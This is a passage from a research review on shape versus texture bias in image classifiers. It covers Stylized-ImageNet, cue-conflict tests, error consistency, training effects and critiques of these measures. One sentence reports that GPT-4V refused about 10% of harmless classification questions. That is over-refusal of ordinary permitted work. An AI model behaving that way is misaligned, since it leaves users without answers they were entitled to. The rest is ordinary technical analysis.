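Xu and colleagues used this score to sort the conditions into reference, near, far and extreme groups. People performed at chance in the extreme group. Restyled images belong to the far group, and people recognised them well above chance but significantly less often than undistorted pictures. For sketches, the drop in human accuracy did not reach the study's threshold for significance.

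The exact position of restyled images on this scale is uncertain because the test used only five observers and one strength of stylization. But a perfect score is clearly the wrong standard for Stylized-ImageNet. When a classifier gets a restyled image wrong, a person who saw it for a fifth of a second might well have got it wrong too.

### Do people and models fail on the same images?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. To detect this, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency. They count the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong, then correct for the agreement expected by chance:

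error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 images right and a model gets 80. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 56 images (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on 6 (0.3 × 0.2), so their expected agreement would be 0.62. If they are actually both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, the observed agreement is 0.70, and error consistency is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.21. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

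On restyled images, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.56 with VGG-16, an older and quite different CNN, and 0.43 with a small vision transformer. All three were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its error consistency with another ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, was only 0.09. Geirhos and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They suggest that models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, almost regardless of architecture, and therefore fail on the same images.

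More accurate models did not make more human-like errors on restyled images. This was true of all 12 sets on which the best models beat people. On the five sets where people did better, accuracy predicted error consistency with people almost perfectly. Noisy Student had the highest average accuracy across the 17 sets, but its average error consistency with people was 0.17, below the 0.21 of an ordinary ResNet-50.

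Both results need qualifying, because the formula for error consistency only allows a value of 1 if the two observers are equally accurate. If a person gets 70% right and a model 95%, they can agree on at most 75% of the images, while chance alone would give 68%. The highest possible error consistency is then 0.07 / 0.32, or 0.22. A model that outperforms people must therefore have fairly low error consistency with them, even if it fails only on images that people also get wrong. This limit probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.56 and 0.09, because training on restyled images makes a network much more accurate on them.

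Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on images they both got wrong, again correcting for chance. In the far group, people rarely agreed on a wrong answer except on restyled images, blurred images and images with one kind of local scrambling.

If several people independently mistake a restyled bird for an airplane, something in the picture probably looks like an airplane. Xu and colleagues call these misleading cues "false leads". This is another form of the label problem. A classifier that answers "airplane" has made the mistake a person would make, but in a plain accuracy score it counts the same as any other error.

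Of the 31 models that Xu and colleagues tested, vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, shared people's wrong answers on restyled images particularly often. CNNs hardly ever did so in the far group, whatever the distortion. It is too early to attribute this difference to architecture, because all the CNNs were older designs trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, whereas the vision-language models had learned from far larger collections. Xu and colleagues also leave open whether architecture or training explains the differences between model families.

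### Few scores for recent models

In a comparison of many models by Feuer and colleagues, the best Stylized-ImageNet score was a little over 55%, so those models are far from solving the test. Few scores have been published for models from 2025 and 2026, for which researchers mostly report other tests. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large general-purpose vision model, and *CLIMP* (2026), which describes a model that matches pictures with text, both give results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. These datasets contain real artworks and sketches of ImageNet classes, not restyled photographs.

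The likely reason is that Taori and colleagues had found that performance on synthetic shifts does little to predict performance on natural ones. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes the five natural test sets from that work as widely used for vision-language models. Its own benchmark has eight test sets, including two that change the style of ImageNet photographs, but neither of these is Stylized-ImageNet.

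Without recent scores, it is hard to say how much classifiers have improved on restyled images. Newer training methods and much larger image collections have raised accuracy on most tests, so the 16.4% from 2018 isn't a reliable guide to how current classifiers perform.

### Cartoons and pencil drawings

The two sets that Hwang and colleagues included are the closest substitute. Salvador and Oberman (2022) made them for *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing* as a cheaper alternative to collecting new photographs. Like Stylized-ImageNet, both sets consist of altered ImageNet pictures that keep their labels, but they were made differently. For ImageNet-Cartoon, they used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce cartoons that another cannot tell from real ones. For ImageNet-Drawing, they used conventional image processing to imitate coloured pencil.

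Neither method uses AdaIN, a Gram matrix or a separate style image for each photograph. Every picture in a set gets the same general look, so the sets are less varied than Stylized-ImageNet. However, artefacts from AdaIN's decoder cannot have caused a classifier's failures on them.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-S is a newer CNN design than ResNet-50. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, and LAION-2B has about two billion captioned pictures from the web. All the models Hwang and colleagues tested also had some training on the standard ImageNet classes.

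| Model | ImageNet | Cartoon | Drawing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 39.1 | 15.5 | Salvador and Oberman |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 54.0 | 23.7 | Salvador and Oberman |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 27.6 | Salvador and Oberman |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3 | 69.0 | 44.6 | Salvador and Oberman |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 46.9 | Salvador and Oberman |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only, with AugReg | 79.2 | 66.2 | 39.1 | Hwang and colleagues |
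| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 81.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 | Hwang and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.9 | Hwang and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 85.5 | 78.2 | 58.4 | Hwang and colleagues |

Every model lost accuracy on both sets, and far more on drawings than on cartoons. ResNet-50 lost 22 points on cartoons and 52 on drawings, while the best vision transformer lost 7 and 27. Accuracy on ordinary photographs only roughly predicts the loss, since DenseNet121 did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but better on both altered sets.

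ConvNeXt-S usefully extends the comparison by Xu and colleagues, which had no CNN of its generation. It matched the vision transformer on cartoons and came within about two points of it on drawings. Poor accuracy on altered styles therefore seems to be a feature of older CNNs, not of CNNs in general.

The rows from Hwang and colleagues compare models with the same architecture but different training. AugReg is a training recipe that randomly alters the training images and discourages the network from memorising them. Among models trained on ImageNet-21K, those that used AugReg scored 10.8 points higher on drawings. Models trained on LAION-2B scored only 3.5 points higher than the AugReg models. The training method may therefore matter as much as the number of images, although the LAION-2B and ImageNet-21K models also differ in other ways.

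A high score is also harder to interpret for a model trained on web images. LAION-2B must include many cartoons and pencil drawings, so these styles are not new to a model trained on it. The model may have learned to ignore texture, or it may have learned what drawn cats look like. Geirhos and colleagues made the same point about CLIP in 2021, though they thought it unlikely that CLIP's training data included many of their exact distortions. Testing with styles that are rare on the web would better distinguish these two explanations.

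### When the style predicts the class

In all the sets described so far, style is unrelated to the label, but in practice the two often go together. Mussard and colleagues give the example of aerial photographs in which the towns were photographed in summer and the countryside in winter. A classifier trained on them could learn to tell the seasons apart instead of the places. It would appear to work, but it would fail on a town photographed in winter.

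Stylized Meta-Album is designed to reproduce this situation in a controlled way. Each of its 12 datasets combines 20 classes, such as bird species, aircraft types or sports, with 20 styles. This gives 400 combinations of class and style, called groups, per dataset and 4,800 in total. A researcher picks K classes and K styles and pairs each class with one style. In the training set, the K matching groups keep all their images, while the remaining groups each keep only a fraction μ. The test set is balanced, so style no longer helps to predict the class.

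Suppose one kind of bird is tied to clouds and another to Chinese painting, with 100 images in each matching group and μ = 0.1. The training set then has 200 images in which the style fits the class and 20 in which it does not. A classifier that uses only style gets 91% of the training images right, but only 50% of the balanced test images and none of those in the two mismatched groups. Because an average would hide this failure, Mussard and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst.

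They compared ordinary training with six methods meant to prevent this kind of error, on eight of the datasets. One of the simplest methods, which discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, was among the best. It often beat a more elaborate method that keeps shifting weight to the groups with the highest error during training, perhaps because that method gives too much weight to small, noisy groups. Knowing the groups helped most when μ was small, meaning that style and class were most closely tied.

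As Mussard and colleagues raised K from 2 to 12, the gap between ordinary training and the methods that don't use group labels narrowed. At K = 12, none of those methods was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the eight datasets. The researchers suggest that a greater variety of styles and classes makes a network rely less on style.

That may be true, but their design also makes style a much poorer clue to an image's class as K grows, so a network gains less from using it, whatever the effect of variety. If the classes are equally large, the share of training images in a given style that belong to its matching class is 1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ). With μ = 0.1, this share is 91% for two classes but only 48% for twelve. Lowering μ as K rises, to keep the share constant, would separate the two explanations.

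Worst-group accuracy also becomes harder to interpret with many groups. Twelve classes and twelve styles give 144 groups, some of them small, so the lowest accuracy among them can be very low by chance. On the harder datasets, worst-group accuracy came close to zero while overall accuracy remained fairly high. Mussard and colleagues found that choosing a model's training settings by the average accuracy of its three worst groups gave better results, even when they judged the final model by its single worst group.

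In another experiment, classifiers trained on images in one style had to label images in another, with unlabelled examples of the new style to adapt to. Average accuracy ranged from about 85% for birds to 40% for plant diseases. Much of this difference probably arises because some subjects are harder to classify in any style. Still, results from ImageNet's everyday objects may not carry over to specialised images, where a classifier may have to detect changes in surface appearance. A diseased leaf often differs from a healthy one mainly in its spots and discolouration, and style transfer can hide both.

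## What happens when shape and texture point to different objects?

When a classifier misclassifies a Stylized-ImageNet picture, its answer seldom shows what it relied on. Cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, are more informative because the texture comes from a different object class than the shape. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images for their 2018 paper and showed them to people and to four CNNs. According to Kim and colleagues, this set is still the most widely used test of its kind.

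### The images

The set covers 16 categories: animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects, ten per category, each showing one object on a white background, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, the textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Many man-made objects, such as bottles, have no such distinctive surface, so for these they used pictures of the same kind of object repeated many times.

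The experiment used a source picture only if all four CNNs classified it correctly. If a network can't recognise a picture of elephant skin alone, its classification of a cat with elephant skin doesn't show whether it relies more on shape or texture.

Combining every object with every texture would give 7,680 images. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, which is few enough for one person to see them all in 47 minutes. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture categories match, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, because they contain no conflict. The score is based on the remaining 1,200.

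People and CNNs recognised almost all the original objects, in both colour and greyscale. CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings. Hybrids look more like a CNN's training photographs than silhouettes and line drawings do, and each has two recognisable answers, one from its shape and one from its texture. If a CNN answers "elephant" for a hybrid with elephant texture, that is positive evidence that it uses texture, whereas a failure on a silhouette shows only that the image lacks something the CNN needs.

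In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues created the conflict without style transfer by cutting texture pictures to the outline of another object, such as a cat-shaped piece of elephant skin. People again favoured shape, but the CNNs preferred texture less strongly than before. The researchers found these images harder to interpret because they separate texture from shape less clearly.

### What people answered

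Ten people saw each hybrid for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They received neutral instructions to choose the category they saw, and were told that they could guess and that there was no right or wrong answer.

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. One group had to ignore the texture and answer by shape. Its answers were almost identical to those of the neutral group, and the two groups' median response times were 827 and 828 milliseconds. The other group had to ignore the shape and answer by texture. It took longer, with a median of 942 milliseconds, and still often chose the shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) puts this group's share of shape answers at about 70%.

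People therefore seem to use shape by default and find it hard to stop. The short exposure may have contributed to this, since a fifth of a second leaves little time to examine texture.

### The score

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a classifier gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 700 other answers on the 1,200 images. Its shape bias is 300 / (300 + 200), or 0.6, because the other 700 answers are not counted. A classifier with 30 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 1,150 others would also score 0.6, although it recognised the shape or texture in only 50 images.

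Kim and colleagues object to the ratio for this reason. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) raises a separate doubt about the images, because removing just the background texture raised ordinary models' scores.

In the neutral condition, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. All four CNNs leaned the other way:

| Observer | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
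|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Many images were hard for both people and networks, and the percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. Still, the difference between people and networks is very large, and it is not limited to these four designs. Geirhos and colleagues found the same preference for texture in a much deeper network, a wide one and a compressed one. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, also favoured texture, so the cause is not specific to ImageNet.

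### Where the preference for texture comes from

CNNs' reliance on texture does not seem to come from an inability to learn shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflicting images, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture. The clearest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter.

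CNNs can learn shape when the labels require it, so Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of texture bias in how networks normally learn from ImageNet.

Random cropping is one cause of the bias toward texture. Standard training uses a randomly chosen part of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area and enlarged to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain only fur but is still labeled "cat". Training on central crops instead of random ones raised shape bias in all four networks tested, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16. It also reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

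Other changes to the training images had a larger combined effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours, blurred the pictures and added noise, each with a probability of 50%. These changes make surface detail less reliable but preserve the main contours. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. All figures are percentages for ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
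|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations with a probability of 75% | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + training three times as long | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

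The number of shape answers more than tripled, so the drop in texture answers is not the only reason the ratio rose. The first three changes nearly doubled the shape bias and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the 5.5-point loss in accuracy came with the larger crops and the later steps.

Labels could also encourage a network to rely on texture, since many of ImageNet's dog breeds are easier to tell apart by coat than by shape. If so, a network that learns without labels should rely less on texture. Hermann and colleagues compared several methods that take the training task from the pictures themselves, then fitted a classifier to each network's features. The results were mixed. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9% after ordinary training with labels and 32.3% after learning to tell how far a picture had been rotated. Learning to match altered copies of the same picture gave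 14.4% with one method, Exemplar, and 37.0% with another, SimCLR.

SimCLR's advantage probably comes from its image alterations, which include colour distortion and blur. A network trained with labels and the same alterations scored 40.4%. But this comparison only partly tests the labels' influence, because every network's final classifier still learned from ImageNet's labels.

More recent evidence supports the idea that texture helps classifiers make fine distinctions. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard CNN with one whose filters had wider gaps between their sampling points, a change that earlier work had linked to greater use of shape. They retrained only the last layer for each dataset. The modified network was more accurate than the standard one on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much less accurate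 on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). They did not test either network on cue-conflict images, and wider gaps may blur fine shapes as well as textures, so the result is only indirect support.

The convolutional design seems to matter less. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that replaced every convolution with attention over small neighbourhoods. Its shape bias was 20.2%, slightly below the matching CNN's 23.2%.

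A network that strongly prefers texture can still contain a good deal of information about shape, even though it makes little use of it in its answers. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal responses of ImageNet networks to cue-conflict images. A classifier trained on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape became harder to recover in subsequent layers.

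### Larger models and different training

Shape bias has varied much more among later models. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models in 2021 and found that vision transformers favoured shape more than most standard CNNs did, though no model reached the human level. Adversarial training and training on restyled images also increased shape bias.

The next table combines figures from Gavrikov and colleagues with those from *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

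| Model | Type | Shape bias (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | CNN | 21 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K | Vision transformer | 42 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
| ViT-22B, 4 billion images | Vision transformer | 87 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | Image–text matching | 57 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt | Image–text matching | 80 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
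| GPT-4V | Vision-language | 48 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Vision-language | 64 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Vision-language | 68 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | Vision-language | 74 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| ResNet-50, "developmental" training | CNN | 90 | Lu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Parti | Generative | 92 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
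| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 93 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
| Imagen | Generative | 99 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |

ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights, scored more than twice as high as ViT-L. It is much larger and was trained on far more images, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and data.

A strong shape bias doesn't require a huge model either. Lu and colleagues raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 34% to 90%, about the level of the children aged four to six in their comparison (88%). Their method imitates the development of human sight from birth to age 25. Training begins with blurred, almost colourless pictures that lack weak contrasts, then gradually adds sharpness, colour and contrast. Lu and colleagues call the resulting shape bias the strongest reported so far, though Imagen's was higher, at 99%.

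A milder version of the schedule reached a shape bias of 70%. It was slightly more accurate than standard training on Ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, scoring 65.0% against 63.0%. An intermediate version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, so the trade-off that Hermann and colleagues found appears here only beyond a certain point. In a separate test on one version, removing weak contrasts mattered most, giving a shape bias of 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone. According to Lu and colleagues, weak contrasts mostly carry texture, and strong ones carry the overall structure.

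Results from 2026 are mixed on whether learning from language makes classifiers favour shape. In March, Kim and colleagues reported cue-conflict tests of OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from 142 million pictures. All three DINOv2 models favoured shape by a statistically significant margin, but only one of three OpenCLIP models did. Kim and colleagues had expected captions to encourage the use of shape, and they attribute the result to flaws in the test. In October, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reported that language guidance shifted classifiers towards shape on a cue-conflict set made from the smaller TinyImageNet. Captions may help in some training set-ups, but they don't guarantee a strong preference for shape.

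### Can a prompt change the preference?

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, usually by passing the picture through a vision network, often one from CLIP, and feeding the result to a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues asked such models which of the 16 categories best described each cue-conflict image. Most chose shape more often than texture, with GPT-4V the main exception. The average shape bias was 61.6% on this task and 63.9% when the models were asked for a short caption instead. GPT-4V also refused to answer about 10% of the questions, though the shape bias figures exclude refusals.

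The language model does not clearly cause the preference for shape. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their own vision networks used alone. Two of the models had a significantly stronger shape bias than their vision networks, two had a significantly weaker one, and the other seven did not differ significantly. The size of the language model also made no consistent difference.

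The wording of the question had a clearer effect. Asking a model to identify the main texture usually reduced its shape bias, whereas asking for the main shape often changed little. To find stronger prompts, the researchers had another language model repeatedly write new ones and told it how each had scored. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with the neutral question, and the best prompts lowered it to 49% or raised it to 72%. These prompts had little effect on how often the model recognised one of the two cues.

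The prompts were tuned on the same images used to measure this range, so new images might give a narrower one. As with the models, telling people to answer by texture weakened their use of shape but did not eliminate it, lowering their shape bias from 96% to about 70%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current systems may follow such instructions better.

CLIP's scores also depend on wording, because it classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. With one description per class, its shape bias was 80%. Combining 80 differently worded descriptions reduced this to 57% but raised its average accuracy on the 17 test sets from the 2021 comparison from 55% to 71%. A shape-bias score for a model that takes text is therefore hard to compare with others unless the prompt is known.

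### Image generators as classifiers

The highest scores come from models built to generate pictures from text. To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, Jaini and colleagues added noise to it. The model then removed the noise once for each class, guided by a description such as "a bad photo of a dog". The class whose reconstruction was closest to the original was the answer. Parti, which is not a diffusion model, directly calculates how probable the picture is given each description. All three models scored within or very near the range for individual people, 92% to 99%.

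Jaini and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models' reconstructions usually lacked texture. They suggest that learning to remove noise biases a model towards coarse structure, because noise hides fine detail first. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) had already proposed that denoising is why texture has little influence.

To test the idea, Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. The 78% is partly due to noise making textures harder to see. With noisy test images, the network's average accuracy on the 17 test sets fell from 56% to 43%, so the stronger shape bias did not make it better at recognising altered images.

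Noise could plausibly explain the scores of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, but not Parti's 92%. The three generators also differ from the ordinary classifiers in training data, size and the resolution of the pictures they receive. Imagen worked with pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine texture. But low resolution probably isn't the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion scored 93% with pictures of 512 by 512 pixels.

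*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines the role of generative training more directly, using models that learn to classify and generate pictures at the same time. Shape bias changed with the relative weight of the two tasks. Before classifying a test picture, these models can also adjust it in small steps to make it more probable under the distribution they have learned. At some weightings, this adjustment moved the picture towards its texture class, and at others it strengthened the preference for shape. The models' answers also varied considerably between object categories, so a single average for each model hides these differences.

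## Do style-transfer tests measure reliance on texture?

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that CNNs trained on ImageNet usually classify images by texture when shape and texture disagree. Whether the networks rely on texture in ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree, is a separate question, although people often summarise the result as showing that they do. Several groups have since tested this more directly, with conflicting results, and have found faults in both the cue-conflict images and the shape-bias score.

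### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish a classifier's preference from its reliance, which are easy to confuse. Preference is the cue the classifier follows when two cues point to different classes. Reliance on a cue is how much the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images depends on that cue. Kim and colleagues add sensitivity, which is how well a classifier recognises objects from one cue alone.

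Suppose a classifier can recognise cats equally well from their fur alone or their outline alone. It is sensitive to both cues but relies on neither, because either is enough. An image of a cat with elephant skin puts the two cues in conflict. If the classifier labels such images "elephant" every time, its shape bias is zero, even though it could classify every ordinary photograph without texture.

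Cue-conflict images measure a classifier's preference between shape and texture. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet comes closer to measuring reliance on texture, because the images have lost their original texture, but restyling also changes other features, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to texture alone.

### What else the texture cue contains

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues give the example of a cue-conflict image that combines the shape of a boat with the "texture" of chairs. A network that classifies this image as a chair may have recognised pieces of a chair that the style transfer carried over.

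Kim and colleagues looked for such leaks across the whole set. For each class, they compared networks' accuracy on the cues in the cue-conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, not silhouettes, which suggests that style transfer preserves local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with the shape measures, though it should not have. This fits the examples of leaked contours, but with only 16 classes, such correlations could also arise because some classes are easier than others in any form.

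The transferred statistics also may not match what people see as texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* compared the Gram matrices of many CNNs with human texture perception. Gram matrices from CNNs that score well as models of the visual system were no closer to human perception. Replacing VGG-19 with a more brain-like network therefore would not reliably make the texture cue more human-like.

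### How much the background matters

Style transfer applies the new texture to both the object and the background. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours the texture class, because a CNN combines evidence from the whole image and the shape occupies only part of it.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested the effect of the background by covering it with a white mask at six levels of opacity. They borrowed their procedure from experiments with children. Each trial used three pictures: an anchor, a picture with the same shape and a picture with the same texture. The network's choice was whichever of the last two produced internal features more similar to the anchor's.

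With the original background, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2% of the time. On a plain white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, while vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. Every model chose shape more often as the background faded. The usual classification procedure gave a very similar pattern.

Results from the similarity procedure call for caution because an untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong preference for shape. The anchor and the shape match covered the same pixels, and that overlap may have been enough to produce the preference. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the models still matched images by shape more often than by texture. In a further test with unfamiliar shapes in random positions, the untrained network performed at about chance.

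In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues measured 86 models on the masked images, using a version of shape bias adjusted for how accurately a model recognises shapes. Masking consistently and substantially increased the score. It raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images would have, so a higher score can come from changing the test images rather than the network.

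This is good evidence that shape bias isn't a fixed property of a network. It is weaker evidence that networks prefer shape, because a white mask also gives the object a crisp outline, which strengthens the shape cue. When Baker and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with the texture of another object, leaving no texture in the background, networks still tended to favour texture. Tartaglini and colleagues reply that filling a silhouette erases the object's internal features and can introduce recognisable features of the other object. The result could plausibly reflect either a preference for texture or these side effects of filling. People saw the same textured backgrounds as the networks and still gave 95.9% shape answers, so the background alone can't explain the difference between people and networks.

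The human figure is also uncertain because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category as a silhouette. Both Burgert and Tartaglini suspect that this encouraged shape answers. People told to answer by texture used the same icons, so their frequent shape answers don't rule out this effect. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own experiment but did not show people cue-conflict images, so how much the icons contributed is unknown.

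### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
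- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw the same photograph twice. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The first ResNet-50 had only basic training, and the second was trained with a modern recipe that used longer training and stronger alterations to the training images.

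| Observer | No global shape | No local shape | No texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

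The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. People also relied most on local shape, but they lost much less accuracy without it. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept without local shape, so the weakness is not built into its architecture. However, EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, although its training drew on 300 million images.

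The photographs were easy, mostly chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, and such pictures may contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on average 62% of accuracy remained without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more when the classes are fine-grained, but 88% of the classes still depended more on local shape. Some of the exceptions make sense, such as zebras, stone walls and guacamole, which depended unusually little on local shape, and bath towels, which depended unusually heavily on texture.

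Reliance also varied with the subject matter. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite photographs depended more on texture than those trained on everyday objects, while networks for medical images often depended heavily on colour. Fields and residential areas are largely defined by their surface pattern, so classifying them may require relying on texture.

### Does removing a cue isolate it better than restyling?

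Blurring and shuffling have a clear advantage over style transfer because they don't add a second object. But they don't isolate a cue cleanly either.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after each alteration. By their measures of fine detail, bilateral filtering left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. Comparing ResNet-50's scores of 80% and 28% therefore compares the effect of removing about half the texture with that of removing most of the shape. If the filter had removed more texture, ResNet-50 would presumably have lost more accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them.

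Shuffling also creates artificial edges where unrelated pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew these edges onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on pictures with the added lines and 7% on shuffled ones. The lines alone accounted for roughly half of its loss, although they also interrupt some of the object's real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling, so the lines account for little of its loss.

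The label "local shape" is questionable too. In a 224-pixel-wide picture, each piece of a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A beak or an eye smaller than one piece survives unless a cut runs through it. BagNets, which use only 33-pixel patches, can identify most ImageNet objects from local evidence of this kind. ResNet-50's large loss therefore suggests that it uses arrangements wider than 37 pixels, some of which people might call global shape. It lost much less with the 3-by-3 grid, whose pieces are about 75 pixels wide, so many of the important arrangements seem to fit within that width.

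Jiang and colleagues tried to compare shape and texture more fairly. They started from the premise that measures of edges and fine detail don't show how badly an alteration damages the information that distinguishes classes. Shifting a photograph five pixels sideways, for example, greatly lowers the shape measures that Burgert and colleagues used but leaves the object as recognisable as before.

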